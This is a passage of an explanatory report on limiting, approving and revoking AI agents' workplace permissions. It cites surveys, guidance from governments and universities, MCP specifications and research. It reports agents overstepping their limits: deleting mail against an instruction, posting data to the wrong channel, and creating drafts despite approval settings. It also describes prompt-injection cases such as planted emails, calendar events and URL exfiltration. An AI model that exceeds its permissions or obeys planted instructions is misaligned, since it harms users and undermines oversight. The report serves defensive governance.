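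Other surveys give different totals because their questions differ. The Cloud Security Alliance found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers an Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 65% of whom reported such actions. Only 29.2% of that 65%, or about 19% of the whole sample, saw a measurable effect on the business, such as exposed data or a financial loss. VentureBeat's figure was 54%, made up of 18% with a confirmed security incident and 36% with a near miss.

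Security companies that sell remedies for the problem commissioned or ran all of these surveys except VentureBeat's. The totals of half to two-thirds depend heavily on wording. The figure for confirmed incidents or measurable harm, a little under a fifth, is a better guide for a firm deciding how much effort to put into precautions, although the two surveys behind it measured slightly different things.

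### What would have stopped these failures?

Narrower access would have prevented the worst harm in several cases. If Yue's agent had been unable to delete mail, her mail would have been safe even when the agent lost or ignored her instruction. Mac's bank report could not have reached his colleagues if his personal agents had not been connected to the company's Slack. In the procurement scenario, the attacker gains only the agent's access, and could do much less with an agent that could draft payments but not approve them.

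Access limits are less effective when a harmful action requires the same permission as a useful one. An agent allowed to order envelopes can usually order desks too, unless someone has set a limit on the amount. The gym agent needed access to the booking system, and only the gym could have stopped it from changing other people's places there.

A reviewer could have caught mistakes that were visible in the action itself, such as removing a stranger from a waiting list, but only if the approval prompt stated the effect and the destination in full. "Post report to Exec-team" might well have looked right to Mac, who had a group chat with nearly the same name. Users also don't always refuse when they have the chance. In Yan's experiment, they had approved most of the overreach that went through under their own rules.

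To guard against a confused deputy, approval also has to come from someone with authority over what the action would affect, whoever made the request. If the patching agent had asked for approval, the prompt would have gone to the employee who wanted the logs deleted.

Neither limiting the agent's access nor having a person review its output stops the fake task about a supplier's bank details. The agent only reads and summarises, so there is little access left to remove, and the administrator who reviews the task list is the person the attacker wants to deceive. Heaton advises checking the original message before acting on anything an assistant suggests about payments. A human reader would see no request in that message to change anything.

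When prevention fails, the damage can sometimes still be reversed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This works for files because the originals stay untouched until the user accepts the changes. Holding an email as a draft gives similar protection, but only until someone sends it.

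## Which actions should an agent be allowed to take?

The office administrator's agent could do hundreds of things, and nobody can write a rule for each. Most governments and universities with rules for agents instead check whether an action can be undone, and whether it reaches other people, spends money, involves sensitive data or changes the agent's own access.

### Five tests

An agent's action can be hard to undo completely. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly: someone must have a full record of how things stood before, the person the agent works for must be able to put them back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A reminder that the agent adds to the administrator's own calendar meets all three conditions. An email to a supplier fails the third once it arrives, even if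 the mail service offers a way to recall it. More generally, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied.

Waghmare and Sufi rate actions from R0, for read-only actions, to R4, which includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. An action takes the rating of its worst effect, and anything the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

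Actions that affect other people should have a separate test because those people haven't agreed to them. For example, a supplier may reroute a van because of one line in an agent's email. Agents can also repeat mistakes quickly, so the same error may go out in hundreds of messages.

Money is the easiest of the five to write a rule about, because a firm can set a limit per order and per month. It shouldn't rely on refunds, though, since a refund for the wrong chairs does not make up for a week without chairs.

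Whether an agent may access sensitive data may depend on the type of agent as well as the action. The *Agentic AI Guidelines* from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, match types of agent to classes of data, though some of the guidelines are still proposals. No agent may access high-risk data, and an ordinary commercial agent may access only low-risk data. An agent under the university's protection may also access moderate-risk data, but it must not keep copies of any that identifies people.

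An agent that can change its own access can undo all the other rules, for example by raising its own spending limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies therefore want organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. In an office, the ban should also cover less obvious changes, such as connecting a new service.

The six agencies also tell organisations to consider how likely an error is. That likelihood depends on the agent and its record as much as on the action, and the main disagreement about autonomy begins here.

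### Reading is not always safe

Many rules treat reading as the safe default, and a firm that lets its agent read freely has already allowed most of what the agent can do. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can reach through MCP and, in their draft ratings, classed 62% as read-only.

Even an agent that only reads web pages can send data out, because a page's address can contain data. In the Slack AI demonstration, a user had to click the link that contained the access key. If a planted instruction makes an agent open such a link itself, the site's owner gets the data without anyone clicking.

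Waghmare and Sufi tested an approval rule on 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read any data, the rule required approval for every later action that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that required approval only for changes would have caught 18. Their rule caught the other 11 because it treated a web visit as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it produced only nine more approval prompts than the simpler rule's 1,895. The runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and because the test replayed past runs, it is unknown whether users would have refused the actions.

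Some tools that appear only to read data can also write it. When Waghmare and Sufi had an AI system suggest ratings, it gave the lowest rating to a tool for searching web pages because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

How much the agent reads also matters. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* warns staff about agents that pull in an entire folder when they need only one file. The contents may go to outside companies, which may keep them in logs or memory. For the administrator's agent, reading a folder of suppliers' messages is a modest risk. Reading the whole mailbox would also expose the notes about sick leave, and each extra message could contain a planted instruction.

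### Why "send an email" is too coarse

Even a rule about one kind of action can be too broad. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, use the example of deleting an email, which may be right or wrong depending on what the email contains, why the user wants it deleted and whether the account is for work. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states more generally that whether an action is legitimate depends on who authorised it, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

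Tsai and Bagdasarian, both at Google, gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email, and compared four sets of rules. With no restrictions, the agent completed 14 tasks on average. With a ban on all changes, it completed none, because every task required some change. When it was allowed to do everything except delete, it completed 12.2 tasks on average but still took inappropriate actions.

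In the fourth arrangement, a separate model wrote a policy for each task from the user's request, without seeing any email contents. For a request to answer urgent work messages, the policy allowed the agent to send mail only from the user's address, only to colleagues and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow the agent to delete anything. The agent completed 12 tasks on average under these policies.

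The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Under the task-specific policies, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort the mailbox.

The researchers invented the tasks and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced, so the completion rates are weak evidence about current agents. The completion rate of zero should still hold, because no model can complete a task that requires a change if the rules forbid all changes.

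Payments raise the same difficulty. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool for sending money. Using the tool is right if the user asked the agent to refund someone, but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule about the tool has to allow both or forbid both. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) puts sending an email in a "conditional" class, between harmless functions and dangerous ones. That seems right, but somebody still has to write the conditions under which the agent may send one.

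An allowed action can also trigger another that no one meant to allow. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives a hypothetical example in which a service desk's agent drafts replies and routes cases. The ticketing system automatically marks a case as resolved after certain replies or routing steps, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases that nobody has dealt with.

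A workable rule specifies the recipient, the subject and any limit. "The agent may answer suppliers on this list about opening hours" takes longer to write than "the agent may send email", but the administrator can predict what the longer rule will allow. Products differ in whether they can enforce such a rule.

### What governments allow

The narrowest rule comes from the six cyber security agencies, whose guidance confines agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and suggest checkpoints for system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records.

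These two rules are compatible because even an agent confined to low-risk tasks can reach a high-impact action, such as deleting files while tidying them. The agencies want controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier work by itself. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Wharton likewise tells staff that oversight is insufficient if the agent's own system chooses what to ask about, unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk.

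Canada's rule is easier to apply to a single action. The Government of Canada says departments should include a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes a system's state, and gives the examples "send, publish, approve, spend, update records". It makes an exception only if both the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". Telling a supplier that the office closes at five has a low impact, but nobody can unsend the message, so on a strict reading a person must check it first.

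In New South Wales, Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) asks each agent's owner to define what the agent can do, what needs approval and "what must remain human-only", and then to lock those limits so that the agent cannot change them. The guidance is voluntary, but the state has also had a mandatory AI policy since August 2026. According to Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, agencies must register every use of AI and refer high-risk uses to a review committee. A single registered use, such as "purchasing", could cover buying both a box of paper and forty desks.

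Australia's federal rules give agents more room to act without prior approval. An addendum that the Digital Transformation Agency issued in June 2026 requires agencies to keep a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop typically approves an action before it happens. According to the government's introduction to the addendum, "on the loop" means that the system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed.

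Australian Government agencies must make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions. For an email, that helps only if a person can intervene before the agent sends it. The government's design rules add that agents must not assign themselves access, and that agencies should maintain approvals for high-impact tools.

### What universities allow

Universities write their rules mainly for individual staff, who are in a position closer to the administrator's than government project teams are. Universities' rules differ a good deal from one another, partly because they are based on different criteria.

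The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, from May 2026, has the broadest approval rule: "Require human review before execution for any AI-suggested action". Taken literally, the rule covers even a mailbox search. The same page lists "Using Agentic AI" under "Prohibited or High-Risk Use", and elsewhere forbids turning on agentic features without the institution's explicit approval. The most natural reading is that staff may not use agents until the university approves them, and must then review every action. A busy employee could easily miss one of these two requirements.

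The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* restricts agents by system. It tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in critical platforms, including "clinical, HR, finance, or research systems". The rule is crude, since it stops an agent from looking up a budget code as well as from paying an invoice, but nobody has to judge individual actions.

The University of Vermont (UVM) and Stanford restrict agents by type of action. UVM's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* bars "unsupervised actions involving sensitive data, financial actions, or system changes" and autonomous decisions about humans. UVM's longer *Agentic AI Guidance* adds external communications to the actions that need human oversight. Stanford wants confirmation before an agent sends messages, changes permissions, publishes, deletes, deploys code or buys anything. It also tells staff to block tools for sending email, changing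 calendars or handling money unless they need them and have approval. The administrator's agent would need several of those exceptions.

The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) sorts whole systems by what they can do:

| Tier | What the AI does | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | Generates content and answers questions | None for actions, because it can take none |
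| 2. Assisted | Makes recommendations inside existing systems, with limited automation | Required for actions |
| 3. Agentic | Runs workflows through tools and connectors | Required, with limited autonomous actions |
| 4. Autonomous | Coordinates work across several university systems, with little or no human intervention | Not required for each action, but executives review the system |

The administrator's agent would belong in the third tier, but the tier alone doesn't determine whether a particular email needs approval. The advantage of tiers over a list of approved products is that a product moves to another tier when it gains new abilities, even if its name stays the same.

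Any list of permitted actions will need revising. The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026) replaced a November 2024 guideline on generative AI. It added a section on agents and a table of permitted and unauthorised uses, which the university expects to update as new uses appear.

### Should a good record earn more freedom?

The six agencies advise confining agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation makes an agent more independent in steps. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* presents this advice to small firms as starting small and widening access only as trust builds. The two recommendations are compatible if agents gain independence only within low-risk tasks. The agencies seem to intend this for now, because they tell organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly until security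 practices and evaluation methods mature. Canada also expects permissions to grow with experience, though it generally wants public servants to authorise consequential actions.

Others think organisations will have to let agents work without a human in the loop, because they lack the staff to review what agents do. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after government cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would give agents minimal privileges, monitor them continuously, and have them do the work and report back. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Phogat compared giving AI such power to giving a child a gun, which leaves the giver responsible for the consequences.

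Unreviewed actions are no safer when reviewers are scarce, and being responsible for those actions doesn't give anyone more reviewers, so neither argument fully answers the other. Rojas's position is stronger than the word "untenable" suggests, because an agent with very little access needs less supervision.

Restricting agents also makes them less useful. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) sees gains in high-volume, rule-based work, such as gathering data for compliance reviews and collating information for staff who assess applications. If the administrator has to approve every reply about opening hours, the agent saves little time.

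A good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an agent has answered 300 questions from suppliers, and somebody checked every answer and found them all correct. The agent's true error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the record only just makes an error rate that high unlikely. A 1% error rate is tolerable for questions about opening hours but not for payments.

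The calculation also assumes that the next 300 questions will resemble the last 300. That assumption fails if the provider changes the model or someone sends an email containing a prompt injection. An attacker chooses when to write, so months of honest email are weak evidence of how the agent will handle an attack.

A good record is a reason to drop approval where an error would do little harm and somebody would notice it, but not where a single error could be serious, because experience makes errors less likely but no easier to undo. An agent should also have less freedom when circumstances change. The six agencies advise reducing autonomy and access after failures, and Canada wants departments to reassess the risks whenever an agent's tools, data sources or permissions change.

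### Twelve actions sorted

The table applies the tests to actions that the administrator's agent might start by itself. It assumes the administrator has checked the agent's drafts for a few months and found them reliable. "Never" means the agent may not take the action even with approval, so only a person can take it.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' messages | Allow | Nothing changes, provided the agent cannot also read the notes about sick leave |
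| Save a draft reply | Allow | The administrator can delete it, and no outsider sees it |
| Tell a listed supplier the opening hours | Allow | Nobody can unsend the reply, but the information is public and a mistake costs little |
| Reorder the usual paper, up to £100 a month | Allow | The limit caps the loss |
| Accept a supplier's new price or delivery date | Ask | It commits the firm, and colleagues may have to be there |
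| Order anything else | Ask | The agent may misjudge what the firm needs, as with the forty desks |
| Move a meeting that a director attends | Ask | The calendar is easy to change back, but people may have rearranged their day |
| Accept a meeting with an outsider | Ask, with exceptions | A hard case, discussed below |
| Tidy the shared folder | Ask | A hard case, discussed below |
| Send on a colleague's sick-leave note | Never | It discloses health information, and nobody can take that back |
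| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | One mistake could misdirect every later payment, and attackers try to cause it |
| Connect a new service or raise its own spending limit | Never | The other rules would no longer hold |

Two of the "allow" rows are looser than Canada or Vermont would accept. Canada's rule, read strictly, would require a check on the reply about opening hours, and Vermont would not let an agent order even paper unsupervised. Both handle far more sensitive matters than a firm of forty people, which can reasonably accept an occasional wrong answer about opening hours or an extra box of paper. If the firm disagrees, it can move either row to "ask" and lose only some convenience.

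The administrator can decline a meeting with an outsider after it has been accepted, but whether that makes the acceptance easy to reverse depends on what counts as part of the action. Waghmare and Sufi ignore a notification that merely accompanies a change, but give their highest rating to a message meant for an outsider. An acceptance is arguably both, since it fills a slot in the calendar and tells the visitor to come. Such questions led to different ratings even within their own small project. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the draft registry and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about what outsiders would see.

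Cancelling a video call a week ahead barely inconveniences the visitor, but cancelling when a sales representative is already on the train wastes a day. Accepting an invitation also shows an outsider when someone is free, which may matter for a director. The firm could let the agent accept video calls with listed suppliers if they are at least three days away and in the administrator's own calendar. For everything else, the agent would propose a time and draft the invitation for a person to approve, which is the second of the four levels Canada uses to illustrate autonomy in scheduling.

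Tidying the shared folder is harder, because "tidy" could mean renaming, moving, merging or deleting. A backup is only a partial safeguard, because restoring it can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent change a file, then made a legitimate edit, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. This brought back the original text but erased the later edit. Merging the versions preserved both the original text and the later edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved. In the administrator's firm, a colleague may spend a morning on a price list before anyone notices that the agent has changed it, and restoring the earlier copy would erase that morning's work.

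The firm can deal with this by dividing the task. The agent may read the folder and write a list of proposed moves and new names without asking. The administrator approves the list, preferably for one small subfolder at first, since Stanford advises starting with small batches. The agent then makes the moves and records each file's old location, but it does not delete anything. Files that look like duplicates go into a separate folder, where colleagues have a month to claim them before the administrator deletes the rest.

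## How can an agent's access be limited and withdrawn?

Staff follow a rule such as "never change a supplier's bank details" because they have read it and would have to answer for breaking it. The office administrator's agent may never receive the rule. If the administrator pastes it into the agent's instructions, the agent will usually comply, but the rule, like Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting, is only text and can't block an action.

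In *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide for the public, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends telling an agent what it must not do as well as what it should do, including whom it may write to, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The AEPD adds that these instructions guide the agent but do not replace permissions and confirmations. They are still worth writing because they probably prevent some mistakes. To prevent the rest, something other than the model has to enforce the limits, as a mail service does when it refuses to send a message without the right permission scope.

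### A separate identity

The administrator's agent works through the administrator's own accounts. In guidance for organisations from February 2026, the AEPD explains that agents could automate little without access to services that require a sign-in. They therefore use either a person's credentials or ones created for software. Some agents instead watch the user's screen and move the cursor, which gives them the same access as the user.

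The firm could give the agent its own account, which might let it read the suppliers' messages and order paper, while the administrator keeps wider rights. If the agent starts sending nonsense, a colleague can disable its account without locking the administrator out of email. Suppliers would also see the agent's own address, which solves part of the disclosure problem.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies consider identity as important as privilege. They warn against secret keys that never change, are shared by several agents or are poorly protected, because anyone who steals one can act as a trusted agent. Sharing can also cause trouble without any theft, as when Shane Mac's bank report ended up in his company's Slack.

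A separate identity doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, and can make it worse if several people use one agent. The purchasing system would identify only the agent's account, not the person who asked for the order. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the same weakness in programs that offer tools to many callers but act with their own credentials. In its example, a shopping cart's number identifies the cart but doesn't prove that the agent presenting the number may use it, so the program has to check ownership on every call. The firm's purchasing system would likewise need to identify both the agent and the person it is acting for.

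### Narrow scopes and short-lived tokens

Organisations often grant agents more access than a task needs. The six agencies cite a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The AEPD advises users to connect only one folder or calendar where the service allows it, and to let the agent read data but not change or delete it without their approval. If the service offers no such limit, users should consider whether the task justifies connecting the entire service.

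The firm may be able to avoid that choice by having suppliers write to a separate mailbox and connecting the agent only to that one. The agent could not then read the notes about sick leave, even if the mail service cannot grant access to less than a whole mailbox.

The Model Context Protocol encourages narrow scopes but doesn't guarantee them. A service should name the scopes that a request needs, and the agent's software should ask for only those. If the service names none, the software asks for every scope that the service lists as supported. That list is meant to contain the minimum for basic functions, but each service's developers decide what goes in it.

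Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a task needs wider access, the software should request a new token that covers both the new scopes and the ones it requested before, so that other tasks keep working. Suppose the administrator's agent starts in January with permission to read mail, gets permission to send it in March for one mailing, and gets permission to delete it in June to clear out old newsletters. In July it can still do all three. The procedure has no step for giving up scopes, so a person has to remove them.

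If a token is stolen, a short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens and requires some other protections. A service must reject any token that was not issued for it, so a token stolen from the calendar connector cannot be used to buy desks. The service also must not pass the agent's token on to another service.

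These controls do little about the agent's own mistakes, since an agent that misreads an email still has a valid token.

### Checks at each call

The six agencies describe what can happen when a system checks permissions only at the start. In their scenario, an organisation's agent sorts customers' support requests and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling program without properly reviewing its access, and grants broad permissions at start-up. An attacker then takes over the scheduling program. Because the agent keeps relying on the stored permissions, the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

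If a service uses MCP's optional authorisation procedure, every request must carry a token, and the service must validate it. The July revision also removed sessions, continuing connections in which a service could keep a record of an earlier check, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A valid token doesn't show that a particular action is sensible. For example, an order for forty desks can pass the same token checks as an order for envelopes. Ehsan Hosseini distinguishes control over connections from control over individual actions, which needs separate enforcement (InfoQ, 2026).

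MCP's rules on authorisation and tools don't define limits on spending or recipients, though such limits are the obvious remedy. A service may decide which scope a request needs from the details of the request, so a purchasing service could choose to require a wider scope for orders above £100. The firm has more control over limits outside the agent, such as a payment card with a monthly cap. If its mail system allows, it could also hold any message from the agent to an address not on the list of suppliers. This is another reason for a separate identity, since a mail rule can't apply to the agent's messages alone if the administrator uses the same account.

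### What MCP requires, recommends and leaves open

In the Model Context Protocol, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. The table applies these distinctions to the rules on authorisation and to the protocol's *Tools* (2026).

| Matter | Required | Recommended | Left to the service or the agent's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Where a service uses it, a valid token with every request, for that service only | Narrow scopes and short-lived access tokens | Whether to use authorisation at all, and whether to issue refresh tokens |
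| Human oversight of tool calls | Nothing | A person who can refuse calls, approval prompts for sensitive operations, a view of the inputs before the call, and a log | How the product shows all this to the user |
| Labels on tools | The agent's software must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the service | Nothing specific | Whether to label a tool, and how much weight to give the label |
| The service's own defences | Access controls, checks on inputs and outputs, and limits on how often an agent can call a tool | Nothing specific | How strict these are |

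Many services use the first option in the last column. According to Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, the programs through which services offer their tools, and 40.55% of them (about 3,200) offered tools without authentication. Some may have good reason, since a tool that reports the weather hardly needs a sign-in, so the percentage doesn't measure how many expose anything private.

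The row on human oversight matters more to the administrator. MCP doesn't require such oversight, so the firm can't tell from "supports MCP" on a product's website whether anyone will see a message before it is sent.

### Why a "read-only" label is not enough

A service can label each tool with four hints that indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. The obvious use is to skip the approval prompt for tools that only read and show it for tools that may make destructive changes.

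By default, the agent's software should assume that an unlabelled tool can change or destroy things and reach outsiders. But many services add no labels, and products differ in how strictly they apply these defaults, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged in a March post.

A tool labelled read-only may still delete files, because the tool's developer writes the label and may lie or make a mistake. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how software could use a label that it could not trust. As a compromise, the reviewers kept the labels as hints. How much a product relies on them depends on what is known about the service.

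Most products treat a connector as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinction. Approving a connector can therefore mean accepting its developer's word about every tool it offers. The six agencies add that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a misleading description can also affect which tool an agent uses.

A firm can safely let a tool's label make its rules stricter. If an unknown service marks a tool as destructive, trusting that label leads at worst to an unnecessary approval prompt, whereas trusting a "read-only" label from the same service could result in lost files. For the connectors it approves, the firm can keep its own list of which tools need approval. For guarantees, it can rely on scopes and other controls that the service's developer can't switch off with a label.

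Even accurate labels describe tools one at a time, but the danger often comes from combining them. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read content from strangers and communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol project cites a demonstration in which researchers put malicious text in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent's calendar connector looks harmless alone, but the agent also had a tool for running code on the user's computer, and the two together were enough for an attack.

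The AEPD warns the public about the same combination, giving the example of an agent asked to summarise new emails and reply to all of them. Users who must combine the three should require confirmation before any action that reaches outsiders. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* describes a similar "rule of 2" in the AEPD's February guidance for organisations, against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action.

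The administrator's agent has all three. It has to read suppliers' emails to be useful, and answering them is half its job, so its access to private data is the easiest of the three to remove. Giving it a separate mailbox for suppliers would remove most of that access.

### Proposed systems and real products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed systems for letting users set these limits and tried out five commercial agents. They focused on permissions that each user can set, rather than a single policy for everyone who uses a product. A single policy might, for example, let a company's agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel agency, and it would not protect someone who never wants to share passport details.

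Michael and Roesner started with 30 papers and proposals and left out nine that did not deal with agents, had no permissions for individual users or described no concrete system. Of the remaining 21, eight were peer-reviewed, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source program without a paper. They classified all 21 by how users specify a rule, how the system derives an internal policy from it, and how the system enforces that policy.

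| Step | What happens | Approaches, from least to most user control |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The user states the rule | No means of doing so; ordinary language; labels for private and public data; fixed choices such as "always", "once" or "never"; structured rules; any program the user cares to write |
| Deriving | The system turns the rule into a policy that it can apply | AI predicts the policy from the request or context; AI translates the user's rule; a fixed procedure translates it; the rule needs no translation |
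| Enforcing | Something detects a breach | Nothing but the model's own compliance; a check by an outside party such as the tool's provider; an AI reviewer; code that AI writes for each task or from the policy; automation without AI; the user |

An administrator might type "reorder the usual paper, up to £100 a month". A model could translate this into a policy with a supplier, a product and a spending limit, and ordinary code could then reliably block any order that breaks it. But if the translation drops "a month", the code will allow a £100 order every day. The code can only enforce the policy it is given, so the administrator should be able to read that policy.

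Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the proposals. Twelve tried to save users work. Six of these let people write rules in ordinary language, five predicted the policy from context, and one predicted it from a few of the user's past decisions. Eleven expressed policies in mathematically precise terms. Twelve enforced policies predictably, through ordinary code or the user's own decisions rather than an AI reviewer. No proposal fully achieved all three aims, though the researchers think one could.

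They also found that none of the proposals included formal verification of its enforcement, which is a proof that the code always applies the policy correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Another two learned from a user's decisions but offered no way to prevent or reverse that learning. This is a serious omission for a persistent agent, because its user may want to withdraw a permission that seemed sensible months earlier.

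The commercial agents did better on changing permissions, but they tended to make users choose between many approval prompts and an automated review that users could hardly see or control. Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and two modes of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. They found no permissions to set in its agent mode, which works in a remote browser. The agent mode opened Gmail without approval, though the chat mode required it.

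Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the underlying request was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user who picks "Needs approval" will expect the agent to ask, even though a draft is fairly harmless and a firm might well allow one. Blocking the tool was the only setting that stopped this behaviour.

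The researchers could not revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to remove it permanently were to uninstall the app or use the operating system's own controls, if it had any. Codex users, by contrast, could switch its automated review on or off, though only for all tools at once. The review was off by default.

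Michael and Roesner ran these tests in late May and early June 2026, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and dots, so the faults they found may be gone. They also could not see the products' internal policies. A firm can still repeat the useful part of the tests in half an hour by choosing a setting, asking the agent to do something the setting should stop, and then trying to withdraw the permission.

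### From approval to withdrawal

Under the standard arrangement in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each employee connects each service without anyone else's approval, and there is no central record. An optional extension, described in MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, moves the decision to the employer. The employer's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, holds a list of approved servers. When an employee's agent tries to reach one, the provider checks the employee's group and role and issues a credential only if the policy allows the connection. The agent's software needs this credential to get an access token.

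The extension is now stable but is off by default. The Model Context Protocol project names Okta as the first identity provider to support it. Claude, the programming tool Visual Studio Code, and services including Asana, Canva and Figma also support it.

It also makes connecting very easy, which can give agents more access than they need. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes a customer that set up 2,000 employees this way, so that new staff log in on their first day with their tools already connected. Nobody sees a consent page for each service. If the IT department approves a connector for a whole group because three people need it, everyone else's agent in that group can use it too. This setup is compatible with least privilege only if the groups are small and somebody has thought about what each one needs.

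A firm of forty people may have no identity provider that supports the extension. It can instead keep a list of connectors that records each one's purpose, scopes, owner and end date. Whoever is responsible for the information in a connected service should approve its entry. For the shared mailbox, that is probably the person who handles staff matters, because the administrator has no authority to decide who else may process a colleague's sick note. The AEPD similarly tells the public that a user's consent does not entitle the user to do whatever they like with other people's data.

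The firm has to set an end date for the agent's permissions, because software can renew short-lived tokens when they expire and a standing permission may have no expiry at all. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), published on 27 October, the same day as the guide, reports the advice against permanent authorisations in its headline. The guide makes an exception for authorisations that are really necessary and whose extent the user understands. The administrator's permission to reorder paper could meet both conditions, but letting it lapse every six months unless someone renews it would still do no harm.

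The AEPD also tells users to review their connections periodically, and again whenever the agent or a connected app gains new functions. The second review is necessary with MCP because a service may change the tools it offers. For example, a connector that could only read invoices may later be able to pay them. The service can notify the agent's software of a change, but the software is not required to alert the firm.

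Reviewers need logs that show whether the agent or the user acted. If both use the administrator's login, the purchasing system will record the agent's order for forty desks as the administrator's. If the agent has a separate identity, the system can record that the agent placed the order on the administrator's behalf. MCP requests include the name of the software that sends them, which helps but doesn't prove the sender's identity, because the software supplies that name itself.

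A useful entry would also record what started the action, which tool the agent called and with what inputs, which permission it relied on, and what happened. Recording what started the action matters because, as the six agencies warn, an attack through a trusted agent leaves log entries that look legitimate. For example, "Order placed by agent" looks normal unless the entry adds "after an email from an unknown address."

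The AEPD regards such logs as a safeguard because they let an organisation trace what happened, but also as a possible means of excessive surveillance and a store of personal data that someone could misuse. If the log copies every message the agent reads, it will hold a second copy of the sick-leave notes. Letslaw's summary of the AEPD's measures includes limiting logs, replacing names with codes and setting retention periods. The firm could keep the full text of what the agent sends and orders, but only a reference to what it reads.

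When something goes wrong, the first step is to pause the agent. Hennis (2026) reports in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that the last of the AEPD's ten recommendations is to know how to stop an agent and revoke its access before the need arises. Yue could not stop her agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. At least two people at the firm should be able to stop the agent and revoke its access, and they should try it once on a quiet day.

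Pausing an agent stops its work but may leave every connection in place. Revoking its access removes that access, and the user may have to do this in several places. The AEPD points out that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and removing a connected app have different effects. Asking the agent in a chat to forget something is not a reliable substitute for using the service's own controls. Revoking access also doesn't recover what the agent has already passed to another company, such as a booking site, so the user has to ask that company to delete it.

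The extension is meant to provide central revocation that takes effect immediately across all the agent software an employee uses. In the published procedure, however, the identity provider takes part in issuing tokens but not in each call. A token issued just before revocation might therefore keep working until it expires, unless the service cancels it. This is a reason to prefer tokens that last minutes rather than days.

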